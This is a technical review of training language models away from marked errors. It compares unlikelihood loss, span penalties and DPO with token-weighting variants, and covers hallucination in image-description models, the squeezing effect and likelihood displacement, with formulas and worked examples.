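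Zhang and colleagues describe the span penalty as letting the model learn flexibly what to penalise within a span, but the formula pushes down hardest on the token to which the model gave the lowest probability, which isn't always the one at fault. If the right translation had been "a blessing in distress", and the vocabulary split "distress" into "dis" and "tress", then "dis" would be fine and the mistake would be in "guise". The span penalty would still push "dis" down twelve times as hard as "guise", which would also make the right word less likely. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, who face a similar problem, assume that a bad phrase is bad from its first token, and say that this is reasonable as long as good replacements don't begin the same way.

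The span penalty also becomes very weak for long spans, because p_span is a product of token probabilities. If a marked sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, p_span is about 0.01 and the push on each token is about 0.002. Separate penalties would push every token with a strength of 0.8, including the correct ones. Widening marks to the whole sentence makes annotators more consistent, but it works poorly with both losses, because the span penalty then has almost no effect and separate penalties penalise a lot of good text.

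Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the span penalty with separate penalties for each token, so the case for it rests on the mathematics and on examples like "disguise". The span penalty is probably the better default for marks a few tokens long, where most of the later tokens only complete what the first one began. For single-token errors, the choice makes no difference.

### Severity and the strength of the penalty

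TWA multiplies the push by a severity weight, so a major error gets five times the push of a minor one at the same probability. If "disguise" is a major error, the push on "dis" is 1.8 rather than 0.37. Cross-entropy never pushes a logit harder than 1, so the push on a major error that the model gives high probability can easily outweigh the push on a correct token nearby.

The weights also affect what happens when annotators disagree, as they often do. Suppose three translators read the same sentence, one marks a single-token word as wrong and the other two accept it. The model then trains on the word twice with cross-entropy and once with the unlikelihood penalty. If it were free to set this one probability, the total loss would be lowest at

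p = 2/(2 + w)

which is 0.67 for a minor error and 0.29 for a major one. With a weight of 1, the model ends up giving the word a probability equal to the share of annotators who accepted it. Negative likelihood has no such middle point. With a weight of 1 the two acceptances win and p goes to 1, and with a weight of 5 the single mark wins and p goes to zero. The unlikelihood loss is therefore much more forgiving of the stray marks that any real dataset will contain.

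Most methods also multiply the whole penalty by a strength, α, whose best value depends heavily on the task and the loss. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tried nine values from 0.0001 to 10,000 on a small model with 220 million parameters. They looked for settings that removed at least three quarters of the unwanted text while changing as little else as possible. For invented facts in news summaries, the best value was 10 with unlikelihood and 1 with negative likelihood. For toxic replies to online comments, it was 1 with unlikelihood and 0.01 with negative likelihood. The lower values for negative likelihood are consistent with its gradient, which doesn't fade as the bad tokens become less likely.

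Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, settled on a far smaller strength, 0.0001. They had no marked spans, and penalised every token in the wrong maths solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, was 35.4% at a strength of 0.0001, 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the strength rose, which suggests that some of the variation is noise, but raising the strength clearly didn't help.

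The gradients on the other tokens add up to p in size, which is never more than 1. Each one is the token's probability multiplied by p/(1 − p). This factor is 99 when p is 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1, so Mu and colleagues conclude that the gradients explode. But the other tokens' probabilities add up to only 1 − p, which cancels the factor's growth.

A more likely reason for the tiny value is that nearly all the tokens in a long wrong solution are not themselves wrong, and the model is confident about most of them. For a token with a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy pushes up with a strength of 0.01, while unlikelihood pushes down with a strength of 0.99. Penalising a whole solution therefore weakens the model's confident choices far more than training on a good solution reinforces them. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the related objection that plain unlikelihood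 training penalises ordinary grammatical tokens and pushes hardest on trivial ones such as punctuation and spaces.

Welleck and colleagues' results with random penalties support the same conclusion. Penalising 90% of the generated tokens instead of 10% halved the number of different words the model used, and left the share of repeats at 43%, no better than before, when the model always picked the most likely token. A penalty strength that works for short, accurate marks may thus be thousands of times too high for whole responses, so a developer should search over powers of ten whenever the type of mark changes.

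### Tokens after the first error

TWA leaves out unmarked tokens after the first error because they are off-trajectory, meaning that they follow text the corrected model should no longer write. Some of these tokens are also right only because of the error. If a translation has the wrong noun, a pronoun that agrees with it may be grammatical and go unmarked, but rewarding the pronoun would teach the model to continue from the mistake.

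TWA still penalises later errors, such as "disguise", even though their prefixes also contain the first error. A model that gives "a blessing in disguise" a high probability after "Give me a story about" will probably also do so after "Give me an example of", so a penalty in the first context is likely to carry over to the second. But the same argument applies to the correct words "a blessing in", so dropping them removes some useful training along with some harmful training.

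Targeted Negative Training keeps the off-trajectory tokens. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi agree that the prefixes of these tokens won't matter for an ideal corrected model, but found in early trials that including the tokens helped to keep the model close to its original behaviour. At unmarked positions, their method trains the model to reproduce the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than to copy the token that appears there. This makes it safer to keep the off-trajectory tokens.

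Keeping the tokens after an error and dropping them also suit different data. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi used the model's own text and wanted to remove one fault while changing little else. A developer in that situation has good reason to keep the later tokens, with the original model's probabilities as the target. Zhang and colleagues used translations by other systems and wanted better translations overall, so the text after an error could contain patterns that their model didn't yet produce. In that situation, dropping the later tokens is more cautious, unless errors come so early that too little text is left.

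### Finding the tokens from a written criticism

Much existing feedback consists of sentences such as "the last word is a mistranslation", with no highlighted text. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), a method that turns such criticism into token marks.

The model reads the same prompt and the same bad response twice. The first time, the prompt includes the real criticism, along with an instruction to write a response that matches it. The second time, a false judgement that praises the response takes the criticism's place. A token that fits the criticism should be more probable in the first case. CUT marks the token as an error if

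p(token | real criticism) > λ × p(token | false praise)

where λ is 1.1 or 1.2. A higher λ marks fewer tokens, with more confidence in each.

Suppose the criticism is that "disguise" mistranslates the last word. The model might give "dis" a probability of 0.6 when conditioned on the criticism and 0.3 when conditioned on the praise. With λ at 1.1, the threshold is 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, so CUT marks "dis". For "guise", which only completes the wrong word, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.95. The threshold is then 1.045, which is above any possible probability, so CUT leaves "guise" unmarked without needing a span penalty. CUT also doesn't mark a comma that is equally likely under both judgements, which answers much of the objection about grammatical tokens.

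By the same arithmetic, CUT can never mark a token whose probability after the false praise is above 1/λ, which is 0.91 for a λ of 1.1 and 0.83 for a λ of 1.2. It therefore misses mistakes that the model is so sure of that it would write them anyway, and these are the errors that the unlikelihood loss would penalize most. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002, however, is enough for a mark. Such marks do little harm, because the unlikelihood loss hardly affects low-probability tokens, and CUT also gives each penalty a weight that grows with the token's probability under the criticism.

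CUT applies separate unlikelihood penalties to the marked tokens and cross-entropy to all the others, including those after an error. It also trains the model to write good responses as usual, and to write the bad response when the criticism is in the prompt. So the bad text gets some positive training, but only when the criticism makes it the right answer.

Training failed to converge when Xu and colleagues penalised every token in the bad responses instead of only the selected ones. Removing the weights did less harm. It lowered the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 52.6 to 48.8, but the model's summaries were about as good as before.

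The criticism has to identify specific faults. Xu and colleagues got poor results with a public set of GPT-4 judgements that mostly praised the responses, so they had GPT-4 write new ones that stated precisely what was wrong. They judged the marks by how well the trained models performed and didn't compare them with human marks, so it isn't clear how accurate the marks are. For translation, a developer in late 2026 can get marks of roughly expert quality by asking a strong model for them directly. CUT's rule is more useful to someone who already has written complaints, such as editors' notes or reviewers' comments, and wants to train on them without highlighting the errors by hand.

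## Training on preference pairs, and using marked errors inside them

An unlikelihood loss can train a model on a single response, while DPO needs two and uses only how they differ. The DPO formula doesn't include an annotator's marks, but researchers have found ways to add them, and in 2026 several groups tried to get the same benefit without any marks.

### From a comparison to a loss

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns hidden scores into chances of winning. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), which measures how good people find it. The chance that a person prefers response A to response B is then

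σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate model to predict this reward, then used reinforcement learning to increase it. To keep the model from drifting too far, they subtracted a penalty for departing from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues build on a known solution to this problem. The model with the best balance of reward and penalty is

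P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is a total over all possible responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. There are far too many responses for anyone to compute it. But the formula can be turned around to give the reward in terms of the model:

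r(x, y) = β log [P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. That leaves only probabilities that a developer can compute, and training adjusts the model so that the formula predicts the annotators' labels:

loss = −log σ(β × M)

M = log [P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)] − log [P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected)]

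The margin M is zero at the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical. It grows when the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, both with a strength of β × σ(−βM). With β at 0.1, a common value, the numbers are:

| Margin M | Loss | Weight σ(−βM) |
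|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO updates the model strongly on pairs it gets wrong and hardly at all on pairs it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The weight shrinks slowly, though. At a margin of 10, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown 22,000-fold since the start of training. The change per token is small because it is spread over many tokens. Two responses of 39 tokens each reach this margin if every chosen token becomes about 14% more likely and every rejected token about 12% less likely.

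The loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. The next section covers this problem, called likelihood displacement.

### What DPO needs

DPO requires two responses to the same prompt, a label for the better one, and a reference model. The prompt must be the same because the normalizing term Z depends on it and cancels only when both responses share it. Tied responses can't form a pair because neither is better. Zhang and colleagues had around ten translations of each source text, which allowed up to 45 pairs per text.

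The reference model adds some computation because the DPO loss needs its probabilities as well as the current model's, while the unlikelihood loss needs only the model in training. The choice of reference also matters when the responses come from other systems, so Rafailov and colleagues then train the reference model on the chosen responses first, to bring it closer to the data.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the loss for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, does not need pairs. It compares each response's log-ratio with a baseline estimated from other examples, rather than with the log-ratio of a paired response. Splitting existing pairs to use KTO probably wastes information. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs with either KTO or DPO. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 39.86 to 40.29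 with KTO and to 41.02 with DPO. Like DPO, KTO judges whole responses, so it is no better at identifying which words were at fault.

### How the blame spreads

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO pushes down the log-probability of every token in a rejected response with the same weight. The table shows the effect on the two "blessing" translations from the background section.

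| Chosen | Rejected | What DPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Give me | Give me | Nothing, because the two terms cancel |
| an example of | a story about | Raises the chosen words and lowers the rejected ones |
| a blessing in | a blessing in | Raises the words after "an example of" and lowers them after "a story about" |
| adversity | disguise | Raises the chosen word and lowers the rejected one |

DPO's updates on "Give me" cancel because those words and everything before them are identical in both responses. The words "a blessing in" also appear in both, but they follow different prefixes, so the model assigns them separate probabilities in each. DPO raises one set of probabilities and lowers the other. Because the same network produces both sets, the two updates partly offset each other. Zhang and colleagues' method, TWA, does not train on these three words.

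Zhang and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much unmarked text DPO penalizes. Their English–German translations average 38.8 tokens, with 11.0% in error spans, or about 4 marked tokens and 35 unmarked ones. When such a translation is the rejected one in a pair, DPO pushes down the probability of roughly eight unmarked tokens for every marked one, apart from any opening the two translations share. The Chinese–English translations average 40.4 tokens, with 13.6% in error spans, which gives about six unmarked tokens for every marked one.

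This is only an average, and the share of tokens in error spans varies widely, with a standard deviation of 19.6 percentage points for English–German. Rejected translations also have more errors than average, because they were rejected for having higher error totals. Annotators miss many errors, so some unmarked tokens should be penalized too.

Counting tokens also overstates the harm, because equal pushes on log-probabilities are not equal pushes on logits. The rejected half of DPO is negative likelihood with a weight in front, so it pushes down the logit of a token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the model gives each unmarked token a probability of 0.8 and each marked one 0.4. The total push on the 35 unmarked tokens is then a little under three times the push on the 4 marked ones, rather than more than eight times. DPO therefore has little effect on the logits of highly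 predictable tokens, such as commas and word endings, which unlikelihood on a whole response pushes down most. The unmarked tokens that DPO pushes down most are those where the model had several reasonable options, such as a choice between synonyms.

### The case for comparing whole responses

DPO can learn from faults that have no location in the text, such as a cold tone, an irrelevant answer or an omission. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains models to extract lists of records from a text. Some of the rejected outputs are copies of the correct list with one record deleted. Every word in such an output is right, but training on the pair still teaches the model to include the missing record.

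The chosen response also gives the model something to write in place of the bad text, which an error mark without a correction doesn't do. The chosen response may also contain errors, but on average its words should be better than the ones they replace.

The penalty on tokens that aren't errors may also even out over many pairs. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) divide the difference between two responses into three parts: the quality that people care about, shallow patterns that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. If "begin" appears in chosen responses about as often as in rejected ones, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over the dataset. Yu and colleagues accept that this random variation doesn't bias the training and only increases the amount of data the model needs to learn which differences matter.

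In pairs like Zhang and colleagues', the upward and downward pushes on unmarked words probably cancel out better than in most preference data. Each text has ten translations, and one near the middle of the ranking is chosen in about half of its pairs and rejected in the other half, so training raises the probability of its unmarked words about as often as it lowers it. The worst translation is rejected in every pair, so training lowers the probability of its correct words, and this is partly offset only for wording that better translations share.

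DPO also teaches the model shallow patterns in the preference pairs, and more pairs with the same pattern will strengthen the effect. For example, if annotators choose answers for their content but those answers tend to be longer, DPO will also teach the model to write longer answers.

Ranked pairs can also require much more data. Yu and colleagues trained the same model either on responses that people had corrected or on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project. With just 200 corrected responses, the model made about as many false statements as it did with all the ranked pairs. The two datasets differed in more than the type of feedback, so this is a loose estimate of how much more data ranked pairs need, but the gap is about tenfold, so they would probably still need more even if the estimate is well off.

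### Corrected and labelled segments

Much of the early work on combining marked errors with DPO focused on models that describe images. These models often *hallucinate*, meaning they mention objects or details that aren't in the picture. A false detail is easy to highlight and is usually a small part of a long, otherwise accurate description.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite the false parts of 1,400 responses and leave the rest alone. The average response had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The original and the corrected version form a pair that differs only where something was wrong. Yu and colleagues then changed the loss so that the corrected segments would count for more. Their method, *dense DPO*, replaces the log-probability of each response with a weighted average:

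score(y) = (1/N) × [sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over corrected tokens]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens. Dividing by N stops longer responses from getting larger scores. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. In an 80-token response with 10 corrected tokens, N is 70 + 50 = 120, so the corrected tokens have 42% of the weight instead of the 12.5% they would have in plain DPO.

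Human judges then looked for hallucinations in 146 responses from each version of the model. The table shows the percentage of responses in which they found any.

| Training | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on human-labelled questions about images | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| The same, then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
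| The same, then dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination that Yu and colleagues headline is for objects, where the rate fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Plain DPO achieved the same reduction. Dense DPO, which gives extra weight to the corrected tokens, was ahead by 2 percentage points on hallucinations of any type, or three responses out of 146, and did worse on numbers. Nearly all the benefit of the human feedback therefore came from the corrected pairs, and the extra weight added little. The pairs already largely localise the errors, because the text before the first correction cancels out and much of the rest is the same in both versions.

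Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used labels without corrections. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, has 16,000 image descriptions by a model called InstructBLIP, in which annotators labelled segments as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective interpretation). Annotators could skip a few words, and the dataset counts skipped words as accurate. There are no pairs. Instead, Gunjal and colleagues apply a DPO-type loss to each segment separately. If r is the log of the segment's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

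−log σ(βr) for a preferred segment

−log σ(−βr) for a dispreferred segment

and neutral segments add nothing.

Like the unlikelihood loss, the loss for dispreferred segments falls to zero as the segment's probability does. But its push on the segment's log-probability depends on how far the probability has dropped since the start of training, whereas the unlikelihood push depends on the current probability. Every bad segment therefore starts with the same weight of one half, even if the model was very unlikely to generate it. The push fades more slowly when β is lower. It halves after the segment's probability has fallen by a factor of 9 when β is 0.5, but only after a fall by a factor of about 59,000 when β is 0.1. At low values of β, the loss therefore behaves much more like negative likelihood.

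Human evaluation found that the method cut InstructBLIP's rate of hallucination by 41% compared with the untrained model, not with plain DPO. Gunjal and colleagues also used the labels to train a model that scores descriptions, had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one with the best score. This cut hallucination by 55%, but the extra descriptions would have to be generated every time someone used the model. Yu and colleagues object that labels without corrections don't show the model what it should have written.

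Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used commercial models instead of human annotators to label hallucinated sentences in a small dataset. They trained a detector on those labels and used it in a pipeline that finds hallucinated sentences and rewrites them to make preference pairs. Their version of the DPO loss also accounts for how severe each hallucination is, much as TWA does with MQM points.

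A developer can also use a mark to decide where a pair should begin and end. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a 2024 method for maths problems, Step-DPO, which finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts it with a correct step that follows the same earlier steps. Both halves of the pair share the steps before the error, so those steps cancel out. The same idea should work for a marked phrase. The example pair would be shortened to "Give me an example of" against "Give me a story about", so DPO could not lower the probability of "a blessing in". A person or model must supply the replacement phrase, but that is less work than writing a whole new translation. CH-Wang and colleagues' stepwise rewrites are similar, but their pairs continue to the end of the answer.

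### Token weights without human marks

Most existing preference data has no error marks, and adding them costs money. Several methods from 2026 try to infer from the model itself which tokens matter.

For each rejected token, Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. It compares this with the gradient for the chosen response in the same pair, and with the average gradient for all the chosen responses in the dataset. If the directions are similar, penalising the token would undo some of what the model should be learning, so the method gives the token a lower weight. In the translation example, "blessing" would probably get a lower weight than "disguise".

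The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so GAW-PO reduces the penalty on correct tokens but never removes it. Calculating the weights for the 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours on high-end chips, compared with 40 for a training run, though a developer can reuse the weights in later runs.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, are mainly concerned with wrong labels. They rank all the tokens in a training batch by probability and compare the token at each position in the chosen response with the token at the same position in the rejected one. If the model finds the rejected token much more probable, PORT treats this as a sign that the annotator may have picked the wrong response. The weight for that position is

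1.5 × e^(−0.3 × (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

with ranks running from 0 to 1. This gives weights between 1.1 and 2.0. The ranks stand in for a quantity that would be expensive to compute, and the correlation between the two is only 0.45. There is also a more basic difficulty. A model that is confidently wrong will give the rejected token a high probability even when the label is right, and that is the case where it most needs the correction. PORT lowers the weight there too.

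*TokenRatio* applies the Bradley–Terry model to single tokens. Its method, TBPO, treats a preference for one response over another as a series of preferences, in which each token of the chosen response beats the token at the same position in the rejected one, up to the end of the shorter response. The two tokens in each comparison follow different prefixes, and one prefix may already be better than the other, so TBPO corrects for prefix quality. One version trains a small extra network to predict the correction, and the other estimates it from how far the model has moved from the reference model.

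Both PORT and TBPO match tokens by position. This works well for the two "blessing" sentences, which line up word for word. But an extra word near the start of one response would shift everything after it, and "blessing" might then be matched with "in".

TAB-PO adds a second term to the unchanged DPO loss. Fodeh and colleagues work with outputs in a fixed format, where a chosen and a rejected response may differ in only one label. The second term is meant to keep DPO from accidentally lowering the probability of the correct label. At each step, it applies ordinary cross-entropy to the tokens in the chosen response that the model gives a probability below some threshold. Its token weights are therefore all-or-nothing and apply only to the chosen response. The method also relies on people more than the others do, since experts curated 40% of the pairs.

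| Method | What the weights depend on | Test | Plain DPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues | Similarity of gradients to the chosen response's | Average of 11 benchmarks, Olmo 3 7B | 41.02 | 41.99 |
| PORT, Zhu and colleagues | Probability ranks within a batch | Win rate with 30% of labels flipped, Llama 2 7B | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| | | The same, Qwen3 4B | 46.3 | 53.6 |
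| TBPO, *TokenRatio* | Estimated quality of the two prefixes | Average of 6 benchmarks, Mistral 7B | 59.30 | 60.95 |
| | | The same, Llama 3 8B | 66.24 | 70.50 |
| TAB-PO, Fodeh and colleagues | Low probability of a chosen token | F1 for detailed codes in clinical communication, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.81 | 80.62 |
| | | F1 for relations in scientific text, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.06 | 56.63 |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods, and the largest gains come from special conditions. Zhu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, which is the problem PORT is designed to handle. PORT's weights also average well above 1, and a constant weight of 1.5 would be the same as raising β by half, so some of its advantage may not come from choosing the right tokens. In Fodeh and colleagues' tests, plain DPO had improved the relation score by only half a point over SFT. Most of TAB-PO's gain therefore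 comes from extra supervised training on tokens that were difficult for the model, and it isn't evidence that DPO was penalizing the wrong tokens in the rejected response.

With ordinary preference data, TBPO improved results on standard benchmarks by less than 2 points on Mistral and more than 4 on Llama 3. Llama 3 did much better on a set of school science questions, scoring 64.1 with TBPO and 56.1 with plain DPO.

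GAW-PO has the smallest average gain, and nearly three quarters of it comes from two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for programming. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8, compared with 33.3 for plain DPO, and did worse than the model had before any preference training. But Dutulescu and colleagues also ran the most informative experiments on whether misplaced blame cancels out. They gradually lowered β, which loosens the tie to the reference model and lets the preference data change the model more. Plain DPO did best at a β of about 0.02, then got rapidly worse and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, which was higher than plain DPO at any setting. Random weights with the same average did worse than GAW-PO's weights, so a lighter penalty can't be the whole explanation. It also matters which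 tokens are penalized, at least when training is aggressive. At ordinary settings, misplaced blame seems to do only modest harm, which fits the idea that much of it cancels out.

All four groups judged their weights by how well the trained models performed. It isn't clear how often a human annotator would have marked the tokens with the heaviest penalties. A developer who already has marks could check this on a few hundred responses, and could also use the marks directly as weights.

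### Image descriptions since RLHF-V

Newer work on image descriptions has moved away from human annotators and towards text that the model has just written. The survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) describes SENTINEL, which uses object detectors to check each sentence and builds pairs of single sentences from the results. It concentrates on early errors because a model that has mentioned one imaginary object is more likely to describe others. TWA handles a similar problem by ignoring the tokens after an error, while SENTINEL tries to prevent the early errors.

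*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards for individual pieces of a description instead of preference pairs. A model first recorded which of 160 kinds of object were present in each of 5,000 images, and people checked samples until they found no more mistakes. During training, the model being trained describes an image, and a program splits the description into short pieces. A piece that mentions an absent object gets a negative reward. One that mentions objects that are present gets a positive reward, mostly for objects the description hasn't mentioned yet, and one that mentions no objects gets a small penalty. Each reward applies only to the tokens in its own piece, so a false claim at the end of a description doesn't penalize a true one at the start.

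Long and colleagues compared this method, SCAPO, with plain DPO and with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that gives every token in a response the same credit. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL. The scores below combine how rarely the model mentions absent objects with how many of the objects present it mentions, so a model can't do well just by writing less.

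| Training | AMBER benchmark | MS COCO images, with the longer object list |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| Plain DPO | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| GRPO, credit for the whole response | 69.9 | 51.4 |
| SCAPO, credit for each piece | 82.8 | 78.7 |

GRPO and SCAPO used the same object annotations, but GRPO made the model worse than it was before training. Long and colleagues explain that with a response-level reward, the model learns to avoid hallucinations by making fewer claims of any kind. SCAPO beat plain DPO by 5.1 points on AMBER and 8.7 on the COCO images. But SCAPO also trains on fresh text and gets its feedback from a different source than DPO, so the comparison with GRPO is better evidence for local credit. SCAPO's rewards for new objects and its penalty for empty phrases probably still account for part of its lead over GRPO.

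Plain DPO also lowered the models' accuracy on direct questions about the AMBER images from 83.9% to 71.8%, a drop that the description scores don't capture. SCAPO raised accuracy to 87.4%. However, SCAPO's feedback covers only whether listed objects are present, so a description that gets a car's colour wrong, or counts three dogs where there are two, earns the same reward as an accurate one. Yu and colleagues' annotators could correct any false detail they noticed, and nearly 60% of their corrections were about something other than which objects were in the picture.

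## Side effects of pushing probability down, and how to limit them

Unlikelihood training and DPO both lower the probability of text that someone judged to be bad. This makes other text more likely, but the penalty doesn't specify which text that should be. The probability may shift to a better wording, or to repeated words, stray symbols or an answer with the opposite meaning.

### The squeezing effect

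When training lowers the probability of one output, much of that probability tends to move to the output that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect*. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent, training that raises the loss on unwanted text, as negative likelihood does.

The four-word example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the least likely word, "that", is wrong, and a developer penalises it in steps of size 1. The last column shows the result of instead removing "that" and scaling up the other words' probabilities in proportion.

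| Next word | Start | Negative likelihood, 1 step | Negative likelihood, 5 steps | Unlikelihood, 5 steps | "that" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| that (wrong) | 0.08 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.05 | 0 |

The penalised word, "that", started with a probability of only 0.08, but after five steps of negative likelihood the probability of "all" has risen by 0.39. Most of that increase came from "the" and "your", which the training did not penalise. Each step raises the logits of the other words in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit of "all" rises three times as much as that of "your" in the first step. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so "your" becomes less likely even though its own logit goes up. Because "all" is now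 more likely, the next step favours it even more.

Side effects are worst when training penalises an output that is already unlikely, because negative likelihood pushes hardest when there is the least probability left to remove. After three steps, "that" has a probability of about 0.001. The next two steps remove almost no probability from it, but they raise the probability of "all" from 0.65 to 0.83.

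Unlikelihood does much less damage here because its push shrinks with the word's probability. But at a single position and with small steps, it follows the same path as negative likelihood, slowing down as it goes. A high penalty strength or a very long run would take it further toward the same damage.

The effect also depends on how lopsided the initial distribution is, since equally likely words would share the freed probability equally. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing explains why reinforcement learning on maths problems improves a model's first answer without helping it find new solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the share of competition problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts didn't rise steadily with more training. This fits their explanation, but anything else that makes a model's answers less varied would produce the same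 pattern.

One remedy alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on a sample of the model's own attempts, favouring those to which the model assigns low probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the score with 128 attempts on one competition set by 10 points, to 63.3.

DPO can cause squeezing when it trains on what *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) calls "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. Every pair starts with a DPO weight of one half, even if the model would never have generated the rejected response, and the weight often fails to suppress updates from these pairs. A much weaker model is therefore a poor source of rejected responses.

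### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO often fails to move the probability it takes from rejected responses to the chosen ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over training, even though the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

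Even with a pair of single tokens, DPO can make the chosen token less likely because of how the model computes logits. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the *hidden vector*, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit measures how well its vector lines up with the hidden vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which changes the logit of every token. If training could set each logit separately, DPO would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the rest alone, and the softmax could then only make the chosen token more likely.

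Suppose only one component of these vectors matters, and it measures disagreement, with values of −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The value for "No" minus the value for "Never" is 1 − 2 = −1, so the hidden vector moves towards agreement. A step of size 1 raises the logit for "Yes" by 1 and lowers the logits for "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2.

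| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| No (chosen) | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 16 to 1 to about 43 to 1, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output one token for agreement or disagreement. They trained each model with one round of SFT on the preferred tokens, then with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

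| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
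| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

The size of a fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm. In the most striking case, Llama 3's fall from 0.99 to 0.03, the probability went to other spellings of the same answer, such as lowercase "yes". Falls matter more when the two tokens had similar meanings, because the probability then often went to the opposite answer.

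For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES). Let H₊ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors at every position in the chosen response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

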